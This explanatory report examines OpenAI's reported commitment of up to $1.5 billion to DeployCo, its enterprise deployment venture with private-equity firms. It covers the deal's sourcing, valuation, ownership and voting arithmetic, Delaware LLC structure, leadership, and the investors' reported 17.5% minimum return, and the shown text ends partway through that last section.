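# OpenAI's up to $1.5 billion commitment to DeployCo, its enterprise joint venture with private-equity firms

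## Background: OpenAI's business customers and the private-equity firms

In April 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pledged up to $1.5 billion, starting with $500 million, to a joint venture with private-equity firms, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture*. The venture, known internally as DeployCo, would help companies use OpenAI's models. Outside investors, including the private-equity firms TPG, Bain Capital and Advent International, were to add another $4 billion. The venture launched on May 11, 2026 as the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026).

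### What OpenAI sells to businesses

Most businesses that use OpenAI's products do so through a subscription, buying a ChatGPT seat for each employee who needs one, under terms meant for workplaces. In April 2026 OpenAI cut the annual-plan price of ChatGPT Business, its plan for smaller teams, from $25 to $20 per seat per month, according to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). At that price, a firm with 100 seats pays $24,000 a year.

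OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model over the internet and receive text back. The model might process complaints forms or invoices without anyone opening ChatGPT. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word. GPT-5.4, its most capable model in March 2026, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to the price list in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4*. A customer that sent the model a 10,000-token contract and received a 1,000-token summary would pay four cents.

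A customer's bill depends a good deal on how it builds its software. Text that the model has recently processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal input price, very long prompts cost double, and customers who need their data to stay in a particular region pay 10% extra. OpenAI has also combined subscriptions with billing by the token. In April 2026 it began offering business teams seats for Codex, its coding tool, with no fixed fee, billed by usage, but in June it stopped selling new seats of this kind on the Business plan.

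By late February 2026, more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). These were individual users, not companies, and they were far fewer than the 50 million consumers who paid for a subscription or the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The gap in revenue was much narrower. *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put the company's revenue at $2 billion a month at the end of March, with more than 40% from business customers, or over $800 million a month and nearly $10 billion a year. Some of this came from the API, whose users are not included in the 9 million, so dividing it by 9 million would overstate the revenue per ChatGPT business user. Still, business customers clearly brought in much more revenue per person than consumers, and OpenAI expected them to provide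 half of its revenue by the end of the year.

OpenAI ended the third quarter of 2026 with annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion, up 77% from a year earlier, and its sales to businesses more than doubled, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The March figure, annualised the same way, is $24 billion.

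### How a private-equity firm works

A private-equity firm, or buyout firm, buys companies mostly with other people's money, tries to make them worth more, and sells them.

The firm begins by raising a fund. Pension funds, insurers, university endowments and wealthy individuals promise it money, which the firm collects as it finds companies to buy. A fund usually lasts ten years, often with an extension of a year or two, and its investors can rarely take their money out early. Firms try to raise a new fund every three to five years, so a large firm has several running at once. TPG, which leads the group of outside investors in DeployCo, raised about $88 billion for private equity over five years and ranked fourth in the 2026 list by the trade publication *Private Equity International*. Bain Capital ranked seventh and Advent ninth.

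The firm typically uses the fund's money to buy a controlling stake in an established business, which then becomes one of its portfolio companies. *Private Equity Funds*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that the firm usually takes control and then engages actively in the company's management to raise its value. An owner with a majority of the votes can replace the chief executive, close a division, or press the company to change the software it runs on, and it can do the same at the next company it buys.

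After some years the firm sells the company to a competitor, to another fund, or to the public through a stock exchange listing. The fund's investors get their money back with any profit, less a share that the firm keeps on top of its fees. Buyers commonly price a company at a multiple of its yearly profit, so a lasting saving of one dollar a year may add several dollars to the sale price. This makes buyout firms unusually keen on anything that could cut costs across many companies at once, such as AI.

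Some private-equity funds buy minority stakes in fast-growing young companies instead of doing buyouts, and a large firm may do both kinds of deal. TPG helped lead OpenAI's funding round that closed in March 2026, so it was already an investor in OpenAI when DeployCo launched.

Private-equity funds do not register with the SEC and do not have to report regularly to the public. That is one reason newspapers so often learn the terms of the industry's deals from anonymous sources. The SEC's guide also warns investors about conflicts of interest. A buyout firm's affiliates sometimes sell services to its portfolio companies, and the firm may gain at the expense of the investors in its fund. The law requires the firm to disclose such conflicts fully. A buyout firm that owns part of a supplier and controls some of that supplier's customers is in at least a similar position.

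### Joint ventures, shares and valuations

In a joint venture, two or more companies pool some of their resources in a separate business that they own together. Unlike in a merger, the partners otherwise operate as before. They may want to share a risk, or to gain access to a partner's customers or skills. One partner may hold most of the shares and make most of the decisions.

A company can issue different kinds of shares. Holders of ordinary equity (called common stock in America) are entitled to a share of whatever remains after the company has met all its other obligations. Holders of preferred equity are paid before ordinary shareholders but after the company's creditors. They often receive a set return on top of the money they put in.

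Suppose a company has 8 million shares, including those set aside for staff, and an investor agrees to buy 2 million new shares at $1 each. The pre-money valuation is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. It equals the price of a new share multiplied by the number of existing shares, as in a worked example by the law firm Perkins Coie, so here it is $8 million. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the post-money valuation as the pre-money valuation plus the new funds, so here it is $10 million, and the investor owns a fifth of the company. If the two sides had meant $8 million as the post-money valuation, the same $2 million would have bought a quarter.

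Now suppose the investor holds preferred shares. The contract entitles the investor to be paid the original $2 million, plus 10% of that sum for each year, before anyone else. It also lets the investor swap into ordinary shares whenever that would pay better. The company has no debts, and its owners sell it after four years. By then, the investor's priority claim is $2.8 million.

| Sale price | Investor's take with ordinary shares | Investor's take with preferred shares | Left for the other owners if the investor's shares are preferred |
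|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.4 million | $2 million | nothing |
| $5 million | $1 million | $2.8 million | $2.2 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $2.8 million | $7.2 million |
| $30 million | $6 million | $6 million | $24 million |

The preferred shares help the investor a great deal in a bad sale, and all of that extra money comes from the other owners. They make no difference when the company sells for more than $14 million, because the investor then does better by swapping them. Not every contract allows the swap, and without it the investor in the last row would get only $2.8 million. In the top row, the contract promised the investor $2.8 million, but the sale raised only $2 million, so the investor gets $2 million. Someone other than the company would have to guarantee the payment for the investor to receive the rest.

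The example also gives some reason to be wary of headline valuations. The $10 million figure comes from pricing all 10 million shares at $1 each, but only the investor's 2 million carry the protection. The other 8 million are presumably worth somewhat less.

OpenAI's own fundraising follows the same arithmetic on a larger scale. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. More investors joined, and the round closed on March 31 at $122 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion. On a simple reading, investors in the round bought about 14% of the company.

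However, OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and some of it is conditional. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion. Its $1.5 billion pledge to DeployCo is small by comparison, at a little over 1% of the round, or about three weeks of revenue at March's rate. In November 2026, OpenAI raised a further $11 billion at a higher valuation of $1.25 trillion, Deutscher reported.

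### Why both sides had a motive to deal

A company that buys seats or tokens still needs somebody to connect the model to its records and software, decide who checks the output, and rearrange people's jobs around it. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her sales staff in April 2026 that the biggest bottleneck was "whether companies can deploy it", the Financial Times reported. Nicholas Lin, who runs products for financial firms at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described much the same problem in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*. Both work for companies that want to sell help with deployment, so they have an interest in saying this, but their account fits with a model being able to summarize a contract for four cents, which is a small part of the total cost of such a task.

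OpenAI needed its business customers to use more of what it sells. By July 2026 it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, and its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that the company went through a slowdown in the first half of the year. The private-equity firms control many midsized companies that would sell for more if AI made them more efficient. Axios noted that such companies often lack the expertise to deploy AI on their own. DeployCo's forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to build and run software for it, were meant to supply that expertise.

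## From first talks to launch, and which terms are confirmed

Most of what is public about DeployCo's terms came out between March 16 and May 11, 2026, largely from anonymous sources. OpenAI's launch announcement then confirmed the outline of the deal, but not the promises to investors that make it unusual.

### March 2026: the talks

The plan became public on March 16, through Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026). Four people told Reuters that OpenAI was in advanced talks with TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield Asset Management. Two of them put the venture's pre-money valuation at about $10 billion, and two said the firms would commit about $4 billion. TPG would invest the most, and all four firms would get board seats, early access to OpenAI's business products, and some influence over how their portfolio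 companies used its technology. Three people said the firms were being offered preferred equity.

Later that day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in talks for $10 billion joint venture with PE firms* (2026) gave the same two figures, also from unnamed people. The second report makes the figures somewhat more credible, although the two newsrooms may well have spoken to some of the same people.

Only Fidji Simo, chief executive of OpenAI's applications business, spoke on the record. She told Reuters that OpenAI was "building a deployment arm" to work directly with companies and partners, and would have more to share "when details are finalized". OpenAI declined to comment on the joint venture itself. Simo therefore confirmed on the first day that something like DeployCo was coming, but she did not confirm any of its terms.

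On March 23, Vinn and Hu of Reuters reported, citing two people, that the preferred equity came with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, well above what such shares usually pay. Investors would also rank ahead of the venture's other partners and get early access to OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic, which was courting buyout firms for its own venture, offered no such return.

The 17.5% may have been part of OpenAI's offer from the start, since the March 16 report had already described preferred equity with priority returns and limited losses. OpenAI may instead have raised its offer after a weak response, as at least two private-equity firms had declined to join either company's venture by the time the 17.5% was reported.

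### April and May 2026: OpenAI's contribution and the launch

The Financial Times first reported OpenAI's planned contribution of up to $1.5 billion around April 22. People with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that the first $500 million would be in OpenAI's own equity and that the other $1 billion was optional. Even the $500 million may not have been final at the time, since the newspaper wrote "in talks to commit" in its headline and "pledged" in its first sentence. The funding round was still open, and its backers expected to close it in early May.

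According to the same report, the 17.5% was an annual return, the investors would leave their money in for five years, and OpenAI would hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary ones. The report also listed Goanna Capital, which by then was among the outside investors.

Other outlets changed some of these details when they retold them. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5bn to PE-linked venture* described the guaranteed return as "targeted", which is a much weaker promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* reported that OpenAI had an option to add up to $1.5 billion to its first $500 million, for a total of up to $2 billion. The Financial Times' text supports neither version.

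On May 4 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had raised more than $4 billion from 19 investors and would keep majority ownership and control. It cited "a person with knowledge of the matter", according to the summary in MT Newswires' *OpenAI Forms $10 Billion AI Deployment Venture With Private Equity Backing* (2026). Some coverage treated the deal as confirmed. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet*, for instance, referred to "Yahoo Finance's confirmation, citing Reuters" of the guaranteed return. But The Decoder noted that Reuters could not independently confirm the Financial Times' account of the return and the super-voting shares, and Quartz reported that the parties had not commented to Reuters on that account. Reuters did have two sources of its own, from March, for a 17.5% minimum return, so the figure was better supported than this chain of citations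 suggests, although it did not come from OpenAI.

A day later, Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) described the deal as complete and cited multiple sources for its structure. Axios put OpenAI's investment at around $500 million and repeated the $10 billion pre-money valuation. It also reported a new detail, a cap on the investors' profits, but its reporter had not been able to learn the level of the cap.

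OpenAI announced the venture on May 11. It said it owned a majority of the new company and controlled it, and it listed 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect a client's software) as partners. It said the company would start with more than $4 billion to pay for growth and acquisitions, beginning with the consultancy Tomoro. OpenAI gave no valuation and did not mention a minimum return, a profit cap, super-voting shares or any contribution of its own. It also did not use the words "joint venture", though its law firm, Cooley, did in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*.

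### Who invested

The ranking at launch closely matched what Reuters' sources had described in March, with TPG in front and the same three firms behind it.

| Rank | Investors that OpenAI named |
|---|---|
| Lead partner | TPG |
| Co-lead founding partners | Advent International, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Founding partners | B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus, WCAS |
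| Consulting and systems integration firms, with no rank given | Bain & Company, Capgemini, McKinsey & Company |

Not all of these are private-equity firms. BBVA is a Spanish bank and Goldman Sachs an American one, while B Capital and Emergence Capital invest in young companies. Bain Capital, the buyout firm, and Bain & Company, the consultancy, are separate businesses. Axios was surprised to see consultancies involved and offered two possible explanations in *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*. The consultancies may learn more about OpenAI's plans and share that with clients, or OpenAI may have persuaded them to help fund a business that will replace them.

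The table names 15 of the 19 partners. One of the missing four may be Thrive, presumably the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital or an affiliate. Advent's published copy of OpenAI's announcement lists Thrive among the founding partners, but OpenAI's own copy does not. The list in *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), published two weeks later by BBVA's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, also omits Thrive. Advent may have used an earlier draft, or OpenAI may have chosen to leave the name out. Even if Thrive is one of the missing four, three partners remain unidentified.

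Sources also disagree on which SoftBank company invested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches professional services business with $4B investment* (2026) named SoftBank Group Corp., the technology investor that also backs OpenAI itself. OpenAI and Cleary Gottlieb, which represented another investor, both named SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecoms carrier and subsidiary of SoftBank Group, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025). The carrier is almost certainly the right one, since OpenAI and Cleary Gottlieb are in a better position to know. It already had a separate venture with OpenAI and SoftBank Group to sell AI services to Japanese businesses.

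Brookfield (2026) appears to be the only investor to have published its contribution, a $500 million investment led by its listed affiliate, Brookfield Business Corporation. This is separate from OpenAI's reported initial contribution, which is also $500 million. If TPG committed the most, as Reuters' sources expected, it committed more than $500 million.

Axios also heard that shareholders in DeployCo could not invest in Anthropic's venture, or vice versa. Goldman Sachs is the exception and backs both, which Axios attributed to both AI companies wanting the bank's help with their stock exchange listings. Any such bar evidently does not cover investing in the AI companies themselves, because TPG (2026) told its shareholders in August that it held direct stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

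### What is confirmed and what is not

The table below sorts the main terms by the best source for each.

| Term | Who says so | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has majority ownership and control | OpenAI | Cleary Gottlieb, for BBVA, repeats it |
| 19 outside partners | OpenAI | 15 named |
| More than $4 billion of initial investment | OpenAI | No breakdown by investor |
| Brookfield invests $500 million | Investor | Brookfield |
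| Commitment lasts several years | Investors' lawyers | Ropes & Gray, for Advent and Bain Capital; only unnamed sources specify five years |
| Commercial agreements with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield | Investors' lawyers | Ropes & Gray; contents not public |
| Pre-money valuation of $10 billion | Unnamed sources | Reuters, Bloomberg, Axios |
| OpenAI contributes $500 million | Unnamed sources | Financial Times, Axios |
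| OpenAI may add $1 billion | Unnamed sources | Financial Times |
| Investors hold preferred equity | Unnamed sources | Reuters, Vinn and Hu |
| Minimum return of 17.5% | Unnamed sources | Vinn and Hu, Financial Times, Axios |
| Cap on investors' profits | Unnamed sources | Axios; level unknown |
| OpenAI holds super-voting shares | One unnamed person | Financial Times |
| Board seats for the four leading firms | Unnamed sources | Reuters, while talks were still under way |
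| Early access to new models | Unnamed sources | Vinn and Hu, while talks were still under way |

Some of the unconfirmed terms are much better supported than others. The minimum return is probably the most reliable, since three news organisations reported it over about six weeks and at least two had their own sources. One person with knowledge of the plans also told the Financial Times that it was a floor and that "we expect it to be much higher". The "we" suggests that this person was involved in the deal, and so would have known the terms but also had a reason to talk up the venture.

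The 17.5% is very likely an annual return, though accounts of it differ. The Financial Times called it annual and remarked that 17.5% is roughly the least a private-equity fund might aim for, which makes sense only as a yearly rate. Vinn and Hu gave no period. Axios wrote that investors could leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain guaranteed", which could mean 17.5% in total, but that is only about 3.3% a year and would be a strange incentive to offer investors.

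The evidence for super-voting shares is weaker because it comes from one person speaking to one newspaper before the round closed. OpenAI's statement that it controls the venture does not confirm them, since a majority owner can usually exercise control with ordinary votes. TPG gave a small hint of preferred equity in August, when it said that part of its investment came through a business called Hybrid Solutions. Hybrid funds often buy investments that fall between a loan and an ordinary share. But TPG also used two other funds' strategies, and its executives praised "the structure of the investment" without describing it.

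Reports also differ on the valuation. Some give $10 billion, while Axios's May 11 headline gives $14 billion, which is the $10 billion pre-money valuation plus the $4 billion of new investment. The Financial Times and MT Newswires wrote only that the venture was worth $10 billion, which a reader could take as the value after investment. The $4 billion would then buy 40% of the company, rather than about 29% at a $10 billion pre-money valuation. Reuters, Bloomberg's March report and Axios all specified pre-money, so $14 billion is the better figure for DeployCo's value at launch.

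It is unclear whether the "more than $4 billion" includes OpenAI's own contribution. TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, said that TPG had committed the money "together with OpenAI" and other investment firms, and SiliconANGLE also counted OpenAI among the contributors. If they are right, the outside investors may have put in only a little over $3.5 billion. But the Financial Times reported $4 billion from investors on top of OpenAI's $500 million, and Bloomberg also reported in May, according to MT Newswires' summary, that the whole sum came from investors. Winkelried was describing the partnership in general terms on an earnings call, so the Financial Times and Bloomberg account seems more likely, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

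## OpenAI's contribution, ownership and voting control

### Cash or shares

It is also unclear whether OpenAI paid for its $500 million equity investment in DeployCo with cash or with its own shares. Companies usually pay cash for such investments, but OpenAI could instead have given DeployCo $500 million worth of OpenAI shares.

The best source, the Financial Times, suggests that OpenAI's contribution was in its own shares rather than cash. It wrote in April that OpenAI would put in "$500mn of its equity", and that DeployCo could use "the OpenAI equity held by the joint venture" to buy technology and intellectual property. The first phrase is open to interpretation, but the second makes little sense if OpenAI paid in cash.

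Most outlets that summarised the Financial Times article dropped the distinction. Reuters wrote that OpenAI would "initially invest $500 million of equity", and Quartz referred vaguely to an "equity stake from OpenAI". The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* probably led many readers to think of cash. PE Insights' *OpenAI's 'DeployCo' wins $4bn from leading PE firms, FT says* kept the detail about acquisitions. All four outlets were summarising the same article, so their looser wording is not evidence against it.

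However, the newspaper's sources spoke before the funding round closed, and the terms may have changed. When OpenAI announced the purchase of Tomoro, it gave no price and did not say whether the sellers would receive cash, OpenAI shares or DeployCo shares. The Financial Times also did not report what form the further $1 billion would take.

Paying in shares would have diluted OpenAI's existing shareholders very little. OpenAI's February 2026 fundraising implied a post-money valuation of about $840 billion. At that valuation, $500 million is about 0.06% of the company and $1.5 billion is about 0.18%. A shareholder with 1% of OpenAI would still have about 0.998% after the company issued all $1.5 billion in shares. The round's final valuation of $852 billion gives almost the same result.

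The cash saving would be more noticeable. OpenAI was projecting a loss of about $14 billion for 2026, according to The Next Web, so $500 million was about 4% of that and $1.5 billion more than a tenth.

Contributing shares would still have cost OpenAI's shareholders about as much at the outset as contributing cash. Investors were eager to buy OpenAI's shares at the time, so the company could presumably have sold $500 million worth and given DeployCo the proceeds. The costs could differ later because the shares can change in value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November. If the share price rose roughly in line, a block worth $500 million in the spring was worth a little over $700 million by November. DeployCo and its outside investors, who would own a small piece of OpenAI through it, would have gained from that rise and lost from a fall.

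DeployCo also cannot easily pay wages with OpenAI shares, and because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, DeployCo could not simply sell them when it needed money. But the shares may work well for acquisitions. To buy an engineering firm for $100 million, for example, DeployCo could offer $60 million in cash and $40 million in OpenAI shares. The firm's founders might like that mix, since OpenAI was planning a stock exchange listing that could value it at more than $1 trillion, according to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026). Founders who stayed on would also have a reason to care how OpenAI did. DeployCo had about $4 billion from other investors to cover wages and rent, so it could accept OpenAI's part in shares.

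### The option to add $1 billion

The last $1 billion of OpenAI's commitment of up to $1.5 billion is reportedly optional, so OpenAI may never contribute it. OpenAI might use the option if DeployCo ran short of money or found a large company to buy.

The option's value depends on the price at which OpenAI could buy shares, which nobody has reported. If DeployCo doubled in value and OpenAI had to pay the new price, its $1 billion would buy $1 billion worth of shares, and the other investors would lose nothing. If the contract fixed the price at the launch level, the same $1 billion would buy shares worth nearly $2 billion, and the difference would come out of everyone's stake, including the outside investors'. A fixed-price option would therefore be a valuable asset in itself, and OpenAI would have an incentive to use it when DeployCo was doing well and least needed the money.

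### How much of DeployCo each side owns

Neither OpenAI nor its investors have published their ownership percentages. Axios reported $4 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, which would give the outside investors 4/14 of the company, or 28.6%. This estimate changes slightly depending on how OpenAI's own contribution is counted.

| Assumption | Calculation | Outside investors | OpenAI |
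|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's $500 million is already part of the $10 billion | 4 ÷ 14 | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenAI's $500 million is extra new money | 4 ÷ 14.5 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| OpenAI adds the whole $1.5 billion as new money | 4 ÷ 15.5 | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| The $4 billion includes $500 million from OpenAI | 3.5 ÷ 14 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| The $10 billion is a post-money figure | 4 ÷ 10 | 40.0% | 60.0% |

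The last row is the least likely, because the better-sourced reports gave a pre-money figure. The third row assumes OpenAI buys all its extra shares at the launch price. If DeployCo doubled in value before OpenAI invested the last $1 billion at the new price, the outside investors would keep 26.7% instead of 25.8%.

All five rows also assume that OpenAI owned all of DeployCo before the investors arrived. That may be wrong, because new companies usually reserve some shares for staff, and DeployCo has more reason than most to do so because it has to compete for engineers. If it reserved 10% of its shares for staff out of OpenAI's part, OpenAI would own about 62% in the second row. The calculation also assumes that the investors' preferred shares convert one for one into ordinary shares, and that everyone pays in full. TPG described the $4 billion as committed, so some of it may arrive over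 several years.

These percentages don't reliably show how profits will be split, because the investors reportedly have a minimum return and a profit cap. They could be entitled to much more than 28.6% of DeployCo's earnings in a bad year and much less in a very good one.

OpenAI has a majority in every row, so its statement that it is the majority owner does not help to choose between them. At a $10 billion pre-money valuation, outsiders would have had to invest more than $10 billion to take the majority.

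OpenAI's reported $500 million contribution accounts for only a twentieth of DeployCo's $10 billion valuation, and DeployCo had almost no history when investors agreed to that price. In April it had begun to hire its own staff, and Brad Lightcap, the OpenAI executive in charge, had overseen the hiring of "dozens" of forward deployed engineers, according to the Financial Times. Even 100 engineers would have to be worth $100 million each to account for the valuation. Tomoro's 150 or so engineers do not explain it either, because DeployCo was to acquire them as part of the launch and could use investors' money to do so.

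Most of the $10 billion must therefore reflect things that are harder to price. OpenAI lent DeployCo its name and some of its staff. By OpenAI's count, more than a million businesses have adopted its products, and some of them will want help. OpenAI also promised that DeployCo's engineers would stay close to its research and product teams, so they could build for what its models would be able to do next. That may be worth a lot to a customer, because an engineer who knows that the next model will read a whole set of accounts at once does not need to spend three months on software to split them up.

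But DeployCo does not seem to have exclusive access to any of this. OpenAI still has its own deployment teams and works with consultancies, including McKinsey and Accenture, and it could share the same knowledge with them. The person who defended DeployCo's value to the Financial Times spoke of it "being the best in the world at AI deployment", which was still only a hope in April. The minimum return probably matters too, because an investor who expects 17.5% a year whatever happens has less reason to haggle over the starting valuation. It seems best to treat the $10 billion as the number the two sides used to divide up ownership, not as an estimate of what DeployCo would have fetched in a sale.

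### Why a majority owner might want super-voting shares

Super-voting shares can let a minority shareholder outvote everyone else. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 with ten votes each, and other investors own 80 with one vote each. The founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. The founder could sell more shares and still keep a majority of the votes while owning more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9%.

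OpenAI holds about 71% of DeployCo's equity, so it does not need super-voting shares to control the company today, which makes the report of them slightly puzzling. The Financial Times had reported the majority stake and the extra votes separately, but PE Insights conflated them when it wrote that OpenAI controls DeployCo "through super-voting shares".

The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI was thinking about its future stake. Every time DeployCo issues new shares to somebody else, OpenAI's percentage falls. Take the first row of the table and price each share at $1, so that OpenAI has 10 billion shares and the investors have 4 billion. DeployCo can then issue another 6 billion shares before OpenAI is down to half of the votes. If OpenAI's shares carried ten votes each, DeployCo could issue another 96 billion. (The ratio of ten to one is only an example, as nobody has reported the real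 one.)

DeployCo might well issue $6 billion worth of new shares, large as that amount is. Companies that grow by acquisition often pay sellers partly in their own shares and give more shares to new staff. DeployCo might also need a second funding round. With super-voting shares, OpenAI could agree to all of this without checking each time whether it would keep voting control.

Contributing OpenAI shares to DeployCo would protect OpenAI's majority as well as its cash, at least until DeployCo had spent the shares. If DeployCo buys a consultancy with OpenAI shares, the sellers become part-owners of OpenAI, and OpenAI's percentage of DeployCo stays the same. Paying in DeployCo shares would reduce that percentage.

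Extra votes would also help OpenAI with decisions that need more than a simple majority. For example, owners sometimes agree that selling the company requires 75% of the votes. OpenAI's 71.4% would fall just short, while ten votes a share would give it 96%. With extra votes, OpenAI could also sell part of its stake to raise money and still keep control. Control also affects OpenAI's accounts, because a parent reports a controlled company's figures as part of its own under a rule called consolidation.

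### What the Delaware company form allows

The Financial Times described DeployCo as a "Delaware-listed LLC". "Listed" here can only mean registered, as DeployCo's shares do not trade on any exchange. The owners of an LLC, or limited liability company, are not personally responsible for its debts. They are formally called members and hold interests instead of shares, so DeployCo's "super-voting shares" would strictly be a class of interests with extra votes.

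The main attraction of an LLC is that its members can replace most of the default rules in Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act with a private contract, the LLC agreement. By default, for instance, members vote in proportion to their share of the company's profits, and those with more than half decide. This rule would suit DeployCo badly because its investors reportedly come first in line for their return, so in a weak year they might be entitled to most of the profits and therefore most of the votes. OpenAI would probably not have accepted that. The LLC agreement can instead give one class of members ten votes and another class one vote or none. It can also put a board in charge of running the company, specify who appoints the board's members, and list the decisions that need a particular investor's consent.

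The Act also lets the members decide what duties the people in charge owe to everyone else. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must act loyally and carefully, and minority shareholders can sue a controlling shareholder who does business with the company on unfair terms. Much the same duties apply by default to those who control an LLC, but the LLC agreement can narrow or remove them. It cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from exploiting a gap in the contract to deprive the other of what they had agreed. That protection is much weaker, because courts use it to fill gaps in a contract and not to rewrite a bad bargain.

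This could matter a good deal at DeployCo, since OpenAI is both its owner and its supplier. If DeployCo agreed to automate a hospital group's billing for a fixed fee and paid for the tokens itself, an increase in OpenAI's token prices would reduce DeployCo's profit and raise OpenAI's revenue. For each extra dollar DeployCo paid, OpenAI would lose about 71 cents through its stake but gain the whole dollar as a supplier, while the outside investors would lose money with no offsetting gain. Something similar could happen if OpenAI kept the most profitable customers for its in-house engineers and sent the rest to DeployCo. Investors in a corporation could ask a court whether OpenAI had treated them fairly, but in an LLC the answer may depend entirely on what they signed.

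The investors are large firms with good lawyers, so they presumably anticipated this risk. They could have asked for a veto over contracts between DeployCo and OpenAI, or for a formula that sets the price of tokens. The minimum return would also protect them from some of the damage. Outsiders cannot check what protections the investors obtained, because Delaware does not require companies to file their LLC agreements, only a short certificate with little more than the company's name and registered office. OpenAI did not mention DeployCo's legal form when it launched the venture, so the only known basis for calling it an LLC is the Financial Times' unnamed sources.

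### Who runs DeployCo

Lightcap ran the venture before it launched. He joined OpenAI in 2018, was its first finance chief, and became chief operating officer in 2022. In early April 2026, Fidji Simo told staff in a memo that Lightcap would move to a new role leading special projects, including a possible joint venture with private-equity firms. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quoted her calling him "our go-to for complex deals and investments across the company". He would report directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026), based on the same memo, described the joint venture as one of his main efforts. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that he was managing DeployCo.

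On August 11, three months after the launch, Lightcap announced that he was leaving OpenAI to start something new, though he planned to stay for a few more weeks. Forlini's report on his departure did not mention DeployCo or anyone who would take it over. Barret Zoph, OpenAI's head of enterprise sales, had left in June, and Simo, who had been the first to speak publicly about a "deployment arm", had stepped down in early July. OpenAI had therefore lost, or was about to lose, three of the executives closest to the project or to its intended customers. This was presumably unwelcome to investors who had agreed to lock up their money for five years, although Lightcap's job may always have been to get the deal done and then hand over.

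DeployCo's technical leadership looks more stable. Arnaud Fournier has been its chief technology officer since April 2026, according to The Decoder. He co-founded OpenAI's forward deployed engineering team two years earlier, was its first such engineer, and later ran its work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI named no chief executive for DeployCo at the launch. The Decoder's headline called Fournier OpenAI's "deployment chief", which does not mean he is DeployCo's chief executive.

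The Financial Times reported that OpenAI would also second some of its employees to DeployCo. Seconded employees normally keep their contracts with their original employer, which can call them back, so OpenAI has some hold over DeployCo that does not depend on votes. OpenAI described DeployCo both as "a standalone business unit" and as "an extension of OpenAI". The second description seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI controls DeployCo, provides some of its staff and supplies its main product.

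Much less is public about the investors' formal powers. Reuters' sources expected the four leading firms to get board seats, but this remains unconfirmed, and OpenAI did not mention a board when it announced the venture. On TPG's earnings call in August, its executives discussed DeployCo at some length. They described the access and insight that the investment gave them but did not mention a board seat or a veto. This is only weak evidence that TPG has neither, because executives seldom discuss such terms on earnings calls and none of the analysts asked.

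If the four firms got their board seats, they would hear about DeployCo's plans early and could object to them, but they could not necessarily block them. On a board of nine, for example, OpenAI could appoint the other five members and win every vote. To stop a decision, the investors would need a veto right in the LLC agreement. Buyers of preferred shares often ask for a veto over a sale of the company or over new shares that would rank ahead of their own, and firms putting in about $4 billion between them probably did so too. OpenAI's super-voting shares would not override such a veto, because the contract would require the investor's consent however the other owners voted.

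## The investors' minimum return and profit cap

The minimum return is probably the outside investors' most valuable protection, whatever vetoes they negotiated. On the reported terms, they get their money back plus 17.5% a year even if DeployCo does badly, and their profit is capped if it does extremely well. OpenAI has not confirmed either term.

### The reported terms

If DeployCo's owners sold it, the investors' seniority means they would collect their minimum return after the creditors but before OpenAI. Vinn and Hu also reported that the investors would get "downside protection", which may refer to the seniority and minimum return or to a separate promise from OpenAI to cover any losses.

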